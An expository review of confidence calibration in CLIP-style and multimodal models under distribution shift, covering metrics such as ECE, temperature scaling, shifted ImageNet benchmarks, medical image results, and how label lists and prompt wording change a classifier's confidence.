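# Calibration of vision-language and multimodal models under distribution shift

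## Calibration, the two kinds of image-and-text model, and the kinds of shift

Calibration is the agreement between a model's confidence and the share of its answers that are correct at that confidence. If a model attaches a confidence of 80% to two hundred of its answers, about 160 of them should be right. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, write perfect calibration as

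$$P(\hat{Y}=Y \mid \hat{P}=p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ from 0 to 1,}$$

where $\hat{Y}$ is the predicted class, $Y$ the true class and $\hat{P}$ the confidence. A model is overconfident where its confidence exceeds its accuracy and underconfident where its confidence falls short. One model can be both, at different levels of confidence.

Calibration matters whenever someone acts on a model's confidence. Guo and colleagues give the example of a diagnostic network that should pass a case to a doctor when its confidence is low. If the network is 95% confident in its wrong diagnoses, it will not pass those cases on.

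Vision-language models come in two main kinds. Contrastive image-text models, of which OpenAI's CLIP is the best known, compare a picture with a set of class names and pick the closest. Multimodal assistants take a picture and a question and write an answer. People use both kinds on material unlike the data the models were trained, tuned or calibrated on, and this difference is called distribution shift. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) reviews earlier work which found that older types of image classifier lose both accuracy and calibration under shift.

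### Four ways to score confidence

Nobody can check the equation above exactly, because confidence is continuous and a test set is finite. The usual substitute is the expected calibration error (ECE). The tester sorts $n$ answers into $M$ bins by confidence, takes the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin $B_m$, and averages the gaps with the bin sizes as weights:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|.$$

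For example, suppose a model gives 100 answers, 60 with a confidence of 0.9 and 40 with a confidence of 0.6. If 48 of the 60 are right, accuracy in that bin is 0.80 and the gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.10. If 26 of the 40 are right, accuracy is 0.65 and the gap is 0.05. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08, or 8 percentage points. The model is overconfident in the first bin and underconfident in the second, so the two errors partly cancel in the overall averages (78% confidence, 74% accuracy), which differ by only 4 points.

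ECE also has limitations. It ignores the sign of the error, so it treats 8 points of overconfidence the same as 8 points of underconfidence. It also depends on how the answers are binned. Guo and colleagues use 15 bins of equal width, while Tu, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *An Empirical Study Into What Matters for Calibrating Vision–Language Models*, use 15 bins with equal numbers of answers, and the two schemes can give different values for the same model. Worst, a model that gave 74% confidence to every one of the 100 answers above would have an ECE of zero, even though its confidence wouldn't help a user identify the 26 wrong answers.

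Error-detection AUROC measures how well confidence separates correct answers from wrong ones, which is the ability that model lacks. It is the probability that a random correct answer has higher confidence than a random wrong one, with ties counting as half, so chance is 0.5. The 100 answers score about 0.59, which is poor, because 12 of the 26 errors are in the high-confidence group. AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences, so halving all of them leaves it unchanged even if they no longer match the model's accuracy.

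The Brier score is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. A fuller version adds up the squared differences over all classes. Lower is better. The 100 answers score 0.194, and would have scored 0.187 if the model had reported the true rates of 0.80 and 0.65. Miscalibration therefore explains only 0.007 of the total, though this can't be determined from the score alone. The rest comes from how often the model errs and how poorly it separates its errors from its correct answers.

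A risk-coverage curve shows how a model's error rate changes when it answers only the questions where its confidence is above a threshold. Coverage is the share of questions it answers, and risk is the error rate among them. In the example, the model can answer everything at a risk of 26%, or only the 60 high-confidence questions at a risk of 20%. This measure is the closest to how people use confidence in practice. But like AUROC, the curve doesn't show whether the confidences are too high or too low, and it depends on the model's accuracy as well as on how well the confidences rank its answers. A threshold that gave 20% risk on one set of images is also not guaranteed to do so on another.

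### How CLIP arrives at a confidence

In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained CLIP on 400 million pairs of images and texts from the internet. The model has one encoder that turns an image into a vector and another that turns a text into a vector in the same space. Training uses batches of 32,768 pairs. It raises the cosine similarity (the cosine of the angle between two vectors) of each image with its own text and lowers it for every mismatched combination in the batch.

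Zero-shot classification reuses this skill. The user supplies a label list and places each name in a prompt template such as "a photo of a {class}". The template helps because a bare word can be ambiguous: Radford and colleagues point out that ImageNet, the standard collection of labelled photographs, has one class for construction cranes and another for the birds. The text encoder turns each sentence into a vector $t_k$, the image encoder turns the picture into a vector $v$, and a softmax converts the scaled similarities into probabilities:

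$$p_k = \frac{\exp\bigl(s\cos(v,t_k)\bigr)}{\sum_{j=1}^{K}\exp\bigl(s\cos(v,t_j)\bigr)}.$$

The product $s\cos(v,t_k)$ is the logit of class $k$, and the largest $p_k$ serves as the model's confidence.

The scale $s$ strongly affects how confident the model is. Suppose a picture has similarities of 0.27 with "dog", 0.25 with "wolf" and 0.22 with "fox". With $s = 1$, the three probabilities would all be close to a third. With $s = 100$, the logits are 27, 25 and 22, and "dog" gets 88%, "wolf" 12% and "fox" under 1%, even though the similarities for "dog" and "wolf" differ by only 0.02. Radford and colleagues started $s$ at about 14, let training adjust it along with the weights, and capped it at 100 because larger values made training unstable. In the commonly used CLIP models, $s$ is about 100.

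Training therefore fitted the scale to one task. Radford and colleagues note that each training step resembles a classification problem with 32,768 classes and one example of each. A user's list may hold ten class names or a thousand, and the training objective does not ensure that the scale suits either. Later models in the family change the objective. SigLIP, for instance, uses a loss computed on each image-text pair separately, with no comparison across the batch.

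### Temperature scaling

The most common repair is also about the simplest one possible. Divide every logit $z_k$ by a single positive number $T$, the temperature, before the softmax:

$$\hat{q} = \max_k \frac{\exp(z_k/T)}{\sum_{j}\exp(z_j/T)}.$$

A temperature above 1 spreads the probabilities out, towards $1/K$ for each of $K$ classes as $T$ grows, while a temperature below 1 concentrates them. For CLIP, applying a temperature is the same as replacing the scale $s$ with $s/T$, so with $T = 2$ the confidence in "dog" drops from 88% to 69%.

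Temperature scaling cannot change the predicted class. Dividing the logits by a positive number keeps them in the same order, and the softmax gives larger logits larger probabilities, so accuracy stays the same. Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, prove conversely that temperature scaling is the only correction linear in the logits that always preserves the predicted class. Although the order of classes for each image is fixed, a new temperature can reorder the images by confidence when there are three or more classes, and so shift AUROC slightly.

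To fit $T$, one picks the temperature that minimises the negative log-likelihood on labelled examples the model has not trained on. The negative log-likelihood is the average of $-\log$ of the probability given to the true class. Mattei and Loureiro show that this problem is convex and has a single best answer if the model gets at least one of the examples wrong. If it gets them all right, the fit drives $T$ towards zero, which pushes the probability of every predicted class towards 1. This can easily happen with a small calibration set, so they suggest forbidding temperatures below 1.

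With a single temperature, Guo and colleagues cut the ECE of a 110-layer image classifier from 16.5 to 1.3 points on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes. Matrix scaling, which fits a whole matrix of numbers instead of one, raised it to 25.5 because it overfitted. Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2026) prove in *Respect Your Zero-Shot Uncertainty* that raising the temperature always lowers the top confidence, so changing it moves the confidence of every prediction in the same direction. A single temperature therefore can't correct both groups of the 100 answers above, because one group needed lower confidence and the other needed higher.

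Guo and colleagues assume that the training, calibration and test images come from the same distribution. Under shift, this is false by definition, so experiments are needed to show whether a temperature fitted on one kind of image still works on another.

### Multimodal assistants

An assistant writes text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, drawing each token from a probability distribution over its whole vocabulary. It has no label list and produces no single score for its answer, so users must either take a confidence from the token probabilities or ask the assistant how sure it is. For language models, Mattei and Loureiro distinguish next-token calibration, which concerns the prediction of the following token, from semantic calibration, which concerns the answers to questions. The two can differ because "a dog", "it's a dog" and "dog" are different strings that give the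 same answer. These models also have a temperature, but users mostly set it by hand to vary the text, and it is seldom fitted for calibration.

### The kinds of shift

Distribution shift is measured from a reference point. For a classifier trained only on ImageNet, that point is clearly ordinary photographs in 1,000 classes. *The Many Faces of Robustness* (Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues, 2020) quotes the instruction to ImageNet's annotators, "photos only, no painting, no drawings". CLIP, however, learned from a vast set of web data that includes many paintings and drawings. So when researchers test CLIP "under shift", they often mean a shift from the ImageNet photographs on which they tuned or calibrated it, and there may be similar images in its pre-training data. Tu and colleagues likewise note that the usual distinction between familiar and unfamiliar classes is less clear for such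 models.

**New styles and sources.** Five test sets keep ImageNet's classes, or some of them, and change the pictures.

ImageNet-V2 is the mildest shift. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) gathered 10,000 new images, following the original collection procedure as closely as they could. They used the same photo site, a similar period of uploads and the same instructions to annotators. Existing classifiers still lost 11 to 14 points of accuracy. Recht and colleagues attribute the drop to slightly harder images, because the ranking of the models hardly changed. Hendrycks and colleagues cite a later estimate that the drop is only 3.6 points after correcting for statistical bias in how the set was built.

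Hendrycks and colleagues introduced ImageNet-R, which represents a much larger shift. It contains 30,000 renditions of 200 ImageNet classes, including paintings, toys, embroideries and tattoos. ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, misclassifies 7.9% of ordinary photographs in those classes and 63.9% of the renditions. Tu and colleagues keep only the logits of the 200 classes before they score a model, and *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) applies the same restriction. A difference in ECE between ImageNet-R and ordinary photographs therefore reflects the shorter label list as well as the change in style, unless the logits for the photographs are restricted in the same way.

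ImageNet-Sketch does not have this problem, since it matches ImageNet's validation set in categories and size. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Robust Global Representations by Penalizing Local Predictive Power*, built it from sketch-like images to test whether classifiers rely on colour and texture more than on overall shape. Their example of a misleading cue is the background, because people tend to photograph sea turtles in the sea and tortoises on land.

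ImageNet-A contains 7,500 real, unedited photographs selected for being difficult. *Natural Adversarial Examples* (2019) removed every image that ResNet-50 models classified correctly, as well as any whose correct class got more than 15% confidence. The models used for filtering therefore have zero accuracy on the set, and their ECE equals their average confidence. CLIP was not used in the selection, so comparing it with a ResNet on ImageNet-A favours CLIP.

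Crowd workers took ObjectNet's photographs of objects with controlled backgrounds, rotations and viewpoints, according to *Rethinking Natural Adversarial Examples for Classification Models* (2021). *Complementary datasets to COCO for object detection* (2022) reports that 113 of ObjectNet's classes, covering 18,574 images, overlap with ImageNet's, and that the best recognition models of the time did 40 to 45% worse on ObjectNet than on ImageNet. Some of that drop may be unfair to the models. *ObjectNet Dataset* (2020) argues that many pictures show several objects in a cluttered scene, while the scoring accepts the name of only one. A confident "error" might therefore name something that is in the picture.

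**Corruption by severity.** ImageNet-C applies noise, blur, weather effects or digital artefacts to ImageNet's validation photographs, each at five levels of severity. Content and labels stay fixed, so a tester can see whether confidence or accuracy falls faster. The number of corruption types varies by source. *RobustART* (2021) lists 15 and *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* lists 19, so averages over "all corruptions" may cover different sets. Researchers have also disputed whether results on artificial corruptions predict results on natural shifts. Radford and colleagues cite a finding that several techniques help with artificial shifts but often fail to help consistently with natural ones. Hendrycks and colleagues collected 1,000 naturally blurry photographs and found that results on synthetic blur tracked results on real blur. This supports using ImageNet-C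 for blur, but provides little evidence about shifts such as a change of country or camera angle.

**Specialised domains.** Here the subject of the images and the classes change together. EuroSAT contains satellite images, DTD contains textures, and PatchCamelyon contains images of lymph-node tissue with or without tumour. Radford and colleagues found that zero-shot CLIP did poorly on the satellite and tumour images, though they doubt that a zero-shot test means much for a task that most people could not attempt without training either. Low accuracy does not excuse poor calibration, because even a model with no skill at the two-way tumour test could be calibrated by giving a confidence near 50% each time.

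The **label list** can change while the pictures stay the same. Tu and colleagues fit a temperature on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, and apply it to ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch. They also fit on broad names such as "spider" and test on narrow ones such as "black widow", and the reverse. A related test is to tune the model on some of a dataset's classes (the base classes) and evaluate it on the rest (the new classes). The list may also lack the right name, in which case CLIP's probabilities still sum to one but are spread over wrong names.

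**Questions that do not fit the image.** This kind of shift applies to assistants. A tester might show a photograph of an empty street and ask what breed the dog is, pair a question written for one picture with another, or leave the picture out. The assistant should abstain, either by declining to answer or by saying that the image does not settle the question. ECE has no category for abstention, so the tester must first decide whether to count it as a correct answer, a wrong answer, or no answer.

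## How well zero-shot contrastive models are calibrated on unfamiliar images

In 2017, Guo and colleagues reported that modern neural networks were poorly calibrated, unlike those of a decade earlier, and that depth and width were among the factors affecting calibration. In 2021, *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* tested the calibration of newer image classifiers and concluded that CLIP is "well-calibrated given its accuracy". Later papers often cite this finding, but it was based on only two CLIP models, and tests on many more have since qualified it.

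### The 2021 comparison

One of the two CLIP models used a variant of ResNet-50 as its image encoder, and the other used a vision transformer (ViT), a type of network adapted from one first designed for text. All the other classifiers had been trained or fine-tuned on ImageNet, whereas CLIP received only the class names. The researchers set aside 10,000 of ImageNet's validation photographs to fit temperatures. They scored each model on the other 40,000, and on ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-A and ImageNet-C.

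Several recent families of classifier were both more accurate and better calibrated than older ones, so the trend that Guo and colleagues had described no longer held. On the corrupted photographs of ImageNet-C, ECE and the error rate generally rose with severity. ECE rose more slowly for the ViT classifiers and MLP-Mixer, neither of which uses convolutions, than for the other families, including CLIP.

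Across the models in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, those that made more mistakes on shifted images also tended to have a larger ECE. CLIP's ECE was small given its accuracy, but not necessarily small in absolute terms.

Some of the measured error is also noise. The researchers sorted the answers into 100 bins of equal size, so ImageNet-A, with 7,500 images, has only 75 answers per bin. If the true accuracy in a bin is 50%, chance will move the measured accuracy by 4 to 5 points on average. Even a perfectly calibrated model would therefore have an ECE of a few points on that set. The researchers found that this inflation depends on a model's accuracy and on the number of bins. In one family of classifiers, changing the number of bins reversed the apparent relationship between accuracy and ECE. An ECE gap of a point or two between models on a small test set is weak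 evidence that one is better calibrated.

### The effect of the training data

In *A Closer Look at the Robustness of Contrastive Language-Image Pre-Training (CLIP)*, Tu, Deng and Gedeon (2024) tested the claim on 51 zero-shot CLIP models and 127 ImageNet classifiers trained without image-text pairs. Some of the CLIP models were trained on WIT, the web data that OpenAI gathered for the original CLIP. The rest were trained on subsets of LAION, a public collection of captioned images, ranging from 80 million to 2 billion pairs.

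In plots of ECE against accuracy, models trained on WIT and models trained on LAION tended to fall in separate regions. Models trained on different subsets of LAION could have similar accuracy but different calibration. Those trained on the 80-million subset were much worse calibrated than ordinary ImageNet classifiers. Tu and colleagues point out that the favourable conclusion of 2021 was based mainly on models trained on WIT.

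This comparison used existing public models rather than pairs that differ only in their training data, so other differences in training might explain part of the gap between WIT and LAION. But this doesn't affect the more general result that one can't infer a CLIP model's calibration from its accuracy.

The finding seems to conflict with *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, where the amount of pre-training data made almost no difference. The paper compared versions of BiT, a ResNet-based classifier, pre-trained on 1.3 million, 12.8 million and 300 million images. After temperature scaling, the smallest BiT model had an ECE of 1.85, 1.82 and 1.85 points respectively. However, unlike zero-shot models, every BiT model was fine-tuned on ImageNet after pre-training, which may have evened out the earlier data's effect on its confidence.

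The remaining difference is the temperature scaling. In *A Closer Look*, Tu and colleagues also fitted a temperature to each CLIP model. Afterwards, models trained on data from different sources followed a single trend in which more accurate models were better calibrated. So the training data seem to affect mainly how far a model's logits are from the right scale, which a temperature can correct.

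### Contrastive models and ImageNet classifiers, before and after scaling

In *An Empirical Study*, Tu and colleagues extended the comparison to 35 vision-language models, including SigLIP and other relatives of CLIP. Before any correction, neither the vision-language models nor the ImageNet-trained classifiers were reliably better calibrated than the other group. The researchers then fitted a temperature for each model on half of ImageNet's validation images and applied it to the other half and to shifted sets such as ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch. The average ECE of the vision-language models fell to about 0.05, while that of the ImageNet-trained classifiers rose to about 0.15.

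*Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* describes one way that correcting a model's confidence on ordinary photographs can make its calibration worse on unfamiliar images. Some classifiers train with label smoothing, which replaces the 100% target for the true class with a slightly lower one and tends to make them underconfident on ordinary photographs. Such a model might be right on 80% of photographs with an average confidence of 70%, and right on 50% of sketches with an average confidence of 55%. It looks well calibrated on the sketches only because its general underconfidence offsets its overconfidence on unfamiliar images. A temperature fitted on the photographs will raise its confidence on all images, perhaps to 80% on photographs and 65% on sketches, which increases the error on sketches from 5 points to 15.

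The 2021 researchers saw this pattern in EfficientNet-NoisyStudent, the only model family in their study trained with label smoothing. Its calibration seemed to improve under shift until they applied temperature scaling. The same thing may explain the rise to 0.15 in the later study, but this is conjecture.

For a single temperature to work as well as it did on the vision-language models, their logits must be off by a similar factor on familiar and unfamiliar images. Tu and colleagues' figures for four groups of ImageNet-Sketch classes provide some evidence of this. Before correction, the models' average ECE on the four groups was 15, 16, 22 and 13 points, almost identical to the average gap between a model's overall confidence and its overall accuracy (15.2, 16.1, 21.9 and 12.7 points).

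The match means that almost nothing cancelled in the overall gap, whereas errors in opposite directions would have partly cancelled, as they did in the earlier example of 100 answers. Each model must therefore have been off in the same direction at nearly every level of confidence, which is the kind of error a temperature can correct. Tu and colleagues also found that a few dozen labelled images were enough to fit the correction, and they conclude that calibrating these models is "a low-dimensional problem".

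It is less clear why the two groups should differ. One possible explanation is that training fitted CLIP's logit scale to matching images with captions, so the scale may be wrong by a similar factor for a list of class names whether the images are photographs or sketches. An ImageNet-trained classifier learned its logits from labeled ImageNet photographs, so its scale roughly suits those photographs and suits other images less the more they differ. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* supports this second half of the explanation. Most of the classifiers it tested were slightly overconfident on ordinary photographs and became more so as the shift increased, so no single temperature can be right for them at every severity.

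The part about CLIP is conjecture. Testing it would require two models that differ only in their training task. SigLIP would be an interesting case because its scale can't come from competition within a batch. It is one of the 35 models, but the average over all of them doesn't show whether it behaves like the rest.

### One CLIP model on fifteen test sets

An average over many models also doesn't show how much a single model's error varies between kinds of images. Jiang and colleagues measured this for CLIP ViT-B/16, which uses a vision transformer as its image encoder, as a baseline for their work on test-time adaptation. The table lists their results for the unadapted model in order of increasing accuracy.

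| Test set | Content | Accuracy (%) | ECE (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | Aircraft models | 23.88 | 5.42 |
| EuroSAT | Satellite images | 42.01 | 7.22 |
| DTD | Textures | 44.33 | 8.23 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | Sketches | 46.10 | 4.87 |
| ImageNet-A | Photographs selected for difficulty | 47.83 | 8.33 |
| ImageNet-V2 | New photographs of ImageNet classes | 60.86 | 3.14 |
| SUN397 | Scenes | 62.56 | 2.19 |
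| UCF101 | Human actions | 65.05 | 3.06 |
| StanfordCars | Car models | 65.58 | 4.45 |
| ImageNet | Ordinary photographs | 66.74 | 1.96 |
| OxfordFlowers | Flower species | 67.40 | 2.82 |
| ImageNet-R | Paintings, toys and other renditions | 73.97 | 3.54 |
| Food101 | Dishes | 85.24 | 2.15 |
| OxfordPets | Cat and dog breeds | 88.20 | 4.45 |
| Caltech101 | Common objects | 93.31 | 5.07 |

ECE is higher on every shifted version of ImageNet than on ImageNet itself, though only by about a point on ImageNet-V2. It also tends to be higher on sets where the model is less accurate. ECE ranges from 4.87 to 8.33 points on the five sets where accuracy is below 50%, and from 1.96 to 5.07 on the other ten. The rank correlation between accuracy and ECE over all fifteen sets is about −0.5.

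However, that relationship is loose. CLIP is about equally accurate on ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-A, but its ECE is 4.87 points on the first and 8.33 on the second. On Aircraft it gets fewer than a quarter of the images right, yet its ECE is barely higher than on Caltech101, where it gets 93% right. This could happen if CLIP spreads its probability over many similar aircraft, making its confidence about as low as its accuracy.

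The errors also differ in direction. On Caltech101 the model is underconfident at most confidence levels, so an ECE of 5.07 points means that its average confidence is roughly 88% when it should be 93%. On ImageNet-A, some of the adaptation methods Jiang and colleagues tested made the model more confident in answers that stayed the same, and ECE on those answers rose by 9 to 20 points, so the unadapted model can't have been severely underconfident there. A temperature below 1 would improve calibration on Caltech101 but worsen it on ImageNet-A, so the idea that CLIP's logits are off by the same factor everywhere is at best an approximation.

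Where a person checks the low-confidence images, underconfidence is the less harmful of the two errors, since it only adds needless reviews.

These results also come from one model, trained on WIT. They shouldn't be taken as typical of zero-shot models, especially since some of the LAION models were much worse. Before correction, the 35 models in *An Empirical Study* had an average ECE of 13 to 22 points on groups of sketches, compared with 4.87 for CLIP ViT-B/16 on all of ImageNet-Sketch. The comparison is rough because the label lists were different.

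### Medical images

Medical images are a harder case because few pictures and captions on the web resemble them and a confident mistake can hurt someone. *MVC-Bench* (Sharifdeen, Ahamed and colleagues, 2026) tested four general CLIP models and four models trained on medical images and text, using chest X-rays, retinal photographs and images of tissue samples. Most of the results are for models after prompt learning on 16 labelled images per class, with the original zero-shot models included for comparison.

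ECE varied widely across the zero-shot models, more than it did after ordinary prompt learning. A hospital therefore can't assume a typical ECE for a zero-shot model it hasn't tested.

Averaged over seven calibration methods, models trained on medical data generally had a lower ECE than general models. MedCLIP was an exception on chest X-rays. After prompt learning, it had an ECE of 24.0 points on the X-ray collection used for tuning, while BioMedCLIP, another medical model, had 7.8. On X-rays from a different collection, MedCLIP was more accurate than BioMedCLIP (79.2% against 74.6%), but its ECE was 29.0 points against 9.0.

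Sharifdeen and colleagues think the breadth of the training data may be responsible, since BioMedCLIP learned from a much larger collection of 15 million biomedical images and captions. This fits with what Tu and colleagues found for WIT and LAION, but the two models differ in several ways, so comparing them can't establish that the breadth of the data is the cause.

The benchmark also shows that how well a calibration method ranks on one collection says little about how it will rank on another. For each model, the researchers ranked the methods by ECE on one collection and again on a collection from elsewhere, then compared the two orders using Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 if the orders match and −1 if one reverses the other. Across 30 such comparisons, the average correlation was −0.06, and none was significantly positive. With only seven methods to rank, a single comparison needs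 a very close match to reach significance, so the near-zero average is the stronger evidence. The collections differ in equipment, patients and how common each disease is, all at once, so the benchmark can't show which difference changes the ranking.

This is consistent with the 2021 finding that the best models on ImageNet stayed the best under shift, because *MVC-Bench* ranked ways of correcting a given model, not the models themselves. It may therefore be reasonable to choose a model using familiar images even where it isn't reasonable to choose a correction that way.

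Corrections fail to carry over partly because the direction of the error can change with the kind of image. Most of the tuned medical classifiers were underconfident, so Sharifdeen and colleagues designed a training penalty that widens the gap between the logit of the true class and those of the other classes. On images from the collections used for tuning, the penalty gave the lowest ECE in 10 of 12 settings. The two exceptions were models for tissue samples, which were already overconfident. The penalty raised their ECE from 7.0 to 9.9 points and from 6.2 to 8.6 points.

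## How the label list and the prompt wording set a classifier's confidence

A zero-shot classifier's confidence can change even when the image stays the same, because the softmax compares the highest-scoring name with every other name on the label list. The user writes both that list and the template around each name.

### Why a longer list lowers confidence

Let $d_j$ be the best class's lead over rival $j$, measured in cosine similarity. Dividing the top and bottom of the softmax formula by the best class's term gives its confidence as

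$$p = \frac{1}{1+\sum_{j} e^{-s\,d_j}},$$

where the sum runs over all the rivals and $s$ is the scale. Only the leads matter. If a picture matched every name less well by the same amount, the confidence would not change.

If the best class leads every rival by 0.04 and the scale is 100, each rival adds $e^{-4}$, or about 0.018, to the denominator. The confidence is 0.86 with 9 rivals, 0.36 with 99, and 0.05 with 999. Keeping it at 0.86 with 999 rivals would require a lead of about 0.087.

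This example assumes that all rivals are equally close, but in real lists they never are. Most names on a list of a thousand have little to do with a given picture, and a few close rivals can affect confidence more than the length of the list. If the 990 extra names trail the best class by 0.10 instead of 0.04, they lower its confidence only from 0.86 to 0.83. Adding a single name that trails by 0.01 instead lowers it from 0.86 to 0.65.

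A longer label list makes the task harder, so a fall in confidence isn't necessarily a calibration error. In *Delving into the Openness of CLIP*, Ren, Li and colleagues (2022) measured how much harder the task gets, using the classes of CIFAR-100 divided into 20 groups of five. When CLIP ViT-B/32 chose among the five insect names, it classified 81.2% of the insect pictures correctly. With the other 95 names added, its accuracy on the same pictures fell to 57.0%.

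Averaged over the stages of the expansion, the loss was 21 points for medium-sized mammals and half a point for flowers. Ren and colleagues also found that just three names chosen to confuse the model could severely reduce performance. They trace the problem to small margins between the text embeddings of competing classes, which is consistent with the arithmetic above.

Calibration would have held on the insect test only if average confidence had fallen by about 24 points, as accuracy did. Ren and colleagues report accuracy but not confidence, so their results don't show whether this happened.

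The closest direct evidence on confidence comes from *Does Marginal Coverage Guarantee Class-Conditional Safety for Zero-Shot VLMs Under Shift?* (Sharma and Dutta, 2026), which studies classifiers that return a set of names instead of one. A simple version returns every name whose probability exceeds a threshold, which the user sets on labelled images so that the set contains the true name 90% of the time. When Sharma and Dutta added 750 distractor names, that rate fell to about 78 to 80%, because the extra names took some of the probability. With a threshold set on ImageNet photographs, the set contained the true name for 77 to 84% of sketches, depending on the model. If the threshold stays fixed, lengthening the list can therefore lower the rate about as much as a large change in image style does.

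This doesn't measure calibration either. Even a perfectly calibrated model would give the true name a lower probability on a harder task, so it would fall below a fixed threshold more often.

There is also some indirect evidence that confidence and accuracy fall together as the label list grows. Levine, Pikus and colleagues (2023), in *Enabling Calibration in the Zero-Shot Inference of Large Vision-Language Models*, found that the best temperature for a given CLIP model was about the same on test sets with 10, 100, 397 and 1,000 classes. If longer lists generally made the model underconfident, they would have needed lower temperatures. But the test sets also had different images, so some other difference could have offset an effect of list length.

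Measuring ECE while lengthening the label list in steps, with the model and images fixed, would settle how the list's length affects calibration. Direct measurements of this kind are lacking.

### Models that score each name separately

SigLIP is trained pairwise, so its native score for a name does not depend on the other names in the list. These scores don't sum to one, so they can't be read as a distribution over the list. When Sharma and Dutta compare SigLIP with CLIP, they mostly apply a softmax to SigLIP's logits, which makes its confidence depend on the other names again.

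*Language as a Label* (2025) tested SigLIP's confidence on a fixed list of labels, using images of everyday postures. SigLIP spread its scores more evenly than the CLIP-style models, with smaller gaps between the top two labels. Its scores were also more sensitive to the prompt's wording, particularly for postures that look alike. One shared temperature brought the confidence of the CLIP-style models closer to their accuracy but worked less well for SigLIP. The paper attributes this to SigLIP's training, which never makes the classes compete. The result is some evidence that CLIP's training task helps explain why a temperature corrects its confidence so well, though the study covered a narrow task with little data.

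### Synonyms

Suppose a list contains "sofa" and "chair", and a picture's similarity score is 0.02 higher for "sofa" than for "chair". At scale 100, "sofa" gets 88%. If the user adds "couch", and it matches the picture as well as "sofa" does, the two names get 47% each and "chair" gets 6%. The confidence reported for "sofa" almost halves, even though the two names mean the same thing and together get 94%.

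When a label list includes both "sofa" and "couch" and the model splits its confidence between them, whether this counts as miscalibration depends on the scoring. If only "sofa" counts as correct and the model picks "couch" about half the time, accuracy also falls by about half, and the confidence may still match it. If either name counts as correct, accuracy stays high and the model looks severely underconfident.

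ImageNet's two crane classes, the bird and the machine, are an extreme case of label wording limiting confidence. If both are labeled just "crane", the text encoder produces the same vector for each, so the two classes always get equal probabilities and neither can exceed 50%, however clear the picture is.

When labels mean the same thing, it is safer to remove the duplicates, or to combine the synonyms' embeddings into one vector as a prompt ensemble combines templates, than to add up their probabilities. In the sofa example, adding them gives 94%, more than the 88% that "sofa" had on its own, because the list has two names for the sofa and only one for the chair.

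### Broad and narrow names

Narrow names can split the probability in the same way, except that only one of them is right. Suppose a classifier gives a picture 40% for "black widow", 30% for "tarantula", 20% for "garden spider" and 10% for other animals. It is 40% confident that the picture shows a black widow and 90% confident that it shows some kind of spider. Both numbers can be well calibrated, because the first is checked against how often the specific label is right and the second against how often the animal is a spider.

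Problems arise when a user mixes narrow and broad labels. The user can get a broad label by mapping the top-scoring narrow name to its group, but keeping that name's confidence might give "spider" 40% when 90% would be appropriate. Adding up the narrow names' probabilities avoids this but favours groups with many names on the list, as in the sofa example. The user can also put the single word "spider" on the list, but that word has its own embedding, and nothing in the softmax makes its probability equal the sum for the narrow names.

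A label list may also contain both a category and its subcategory, such as "dog" and "poodle". The classifier then splits probability between two correct names for a picture of a poodle, but usually only one of them is marked correct in the test set.

Users can also combine a narrow name and a broad one in a single label. *Improving Zero-shot Generalization and Robustness of Multi-modal Models* (2022) first identified the ImageNet pictures on which CLIP ViT-B/16 had low confidence, then rewrote class names in the form "{child} which is a kind of {parent}". The model's accuracy rose from 21.58% to 38.71% on those pictures and from 64.18% to 67.78% on all of ImageNet. These figures do not show whether confidence on the low-confidence pictures rose as much as accuracy. If confidence did not change, the new names would have made the model more accurate but also more underconfident on those pictures.

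In *An Empirical Study*, Tu and colleagues fitted a temperature using label names at one level of specificity and tested it using names at another. They found that the temperature still reduced ECE.

### Pictures that show none of the listed classes

The probabilities sum to one even when the correct label is missing from the list, so the highest-scoring wrong label gets at least 10% in a list of ten and at least 50% in a list of two.

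A classifier can give a wrong label high confidence when the right one is missing from its list, because confidence depends on how well a label matches the image compared with the other labels. Suppose a user shows a classifier a zebra, but "zebra" isn't among its ten labels. If the image's similarity is 0.24 with "horse" and 0.18 with each of the other nine, "horse" gets 98%. If the user adds "zebra" and its similarity is 0.30, "horse" falls to about 0.2%.

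Pictures that show no listed class can cause a large calibration error even when the model is well calibrated on all other pictures. Suppose 80% of a user's pictures show a listed class, and the model classifies 75% of those correctly, with an average confidence of 75%. On the other 20% it is always wrong, with an average confidence of 60%. Overall accuracy is 60% and average confidence is 72%, so the model is overconfident by 12 points. Every picture in the ImageNet-based test sets described earlier has a label on the list, so the ECE values measured on them don't include this error.

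One alternative is to use the largest logit before the softmax, which keeps the absolute level of similarity and so could reveal that the zebra matches nothing on the list particularly well. However, Allingham, Ren and colleagues (2023) found in *A Simple Zero-shot Prompt Weighting Technique to Improve Prompt Ensembling* that the largest logit also depends on the wording. Templates containing the word "person" got high logits on ImageNet and on SUN397, a dataset of scenes, though neither dataset's classes are about people. The reasons they give are that such words are common in the pre-training data and that people often appear in the pictures without being the thing to classify. A threshold on the largest logit would therefore need resetting whenever the template changed.

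### How the template changes calibration

Users put class names into a template partly because CLIP's training data contained few one-word captions. Allingham and colleagues describe the template as a way to reduce the distribution shift between the training captions and the prompts. In their tests, "A photo of {}." raised CLIP ViT-B/16's accuracy on ImageNet from 63.94% with bare names to 66.37%. It lowered accuracy on the renditions in ImageNet-R from 74.92% to 73.78%, so wording that suits photographs may not suit other pictures.

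A template affects confidence only if it changes the gaps between the classes' similarity scores, because adding the same amount to every score leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged.

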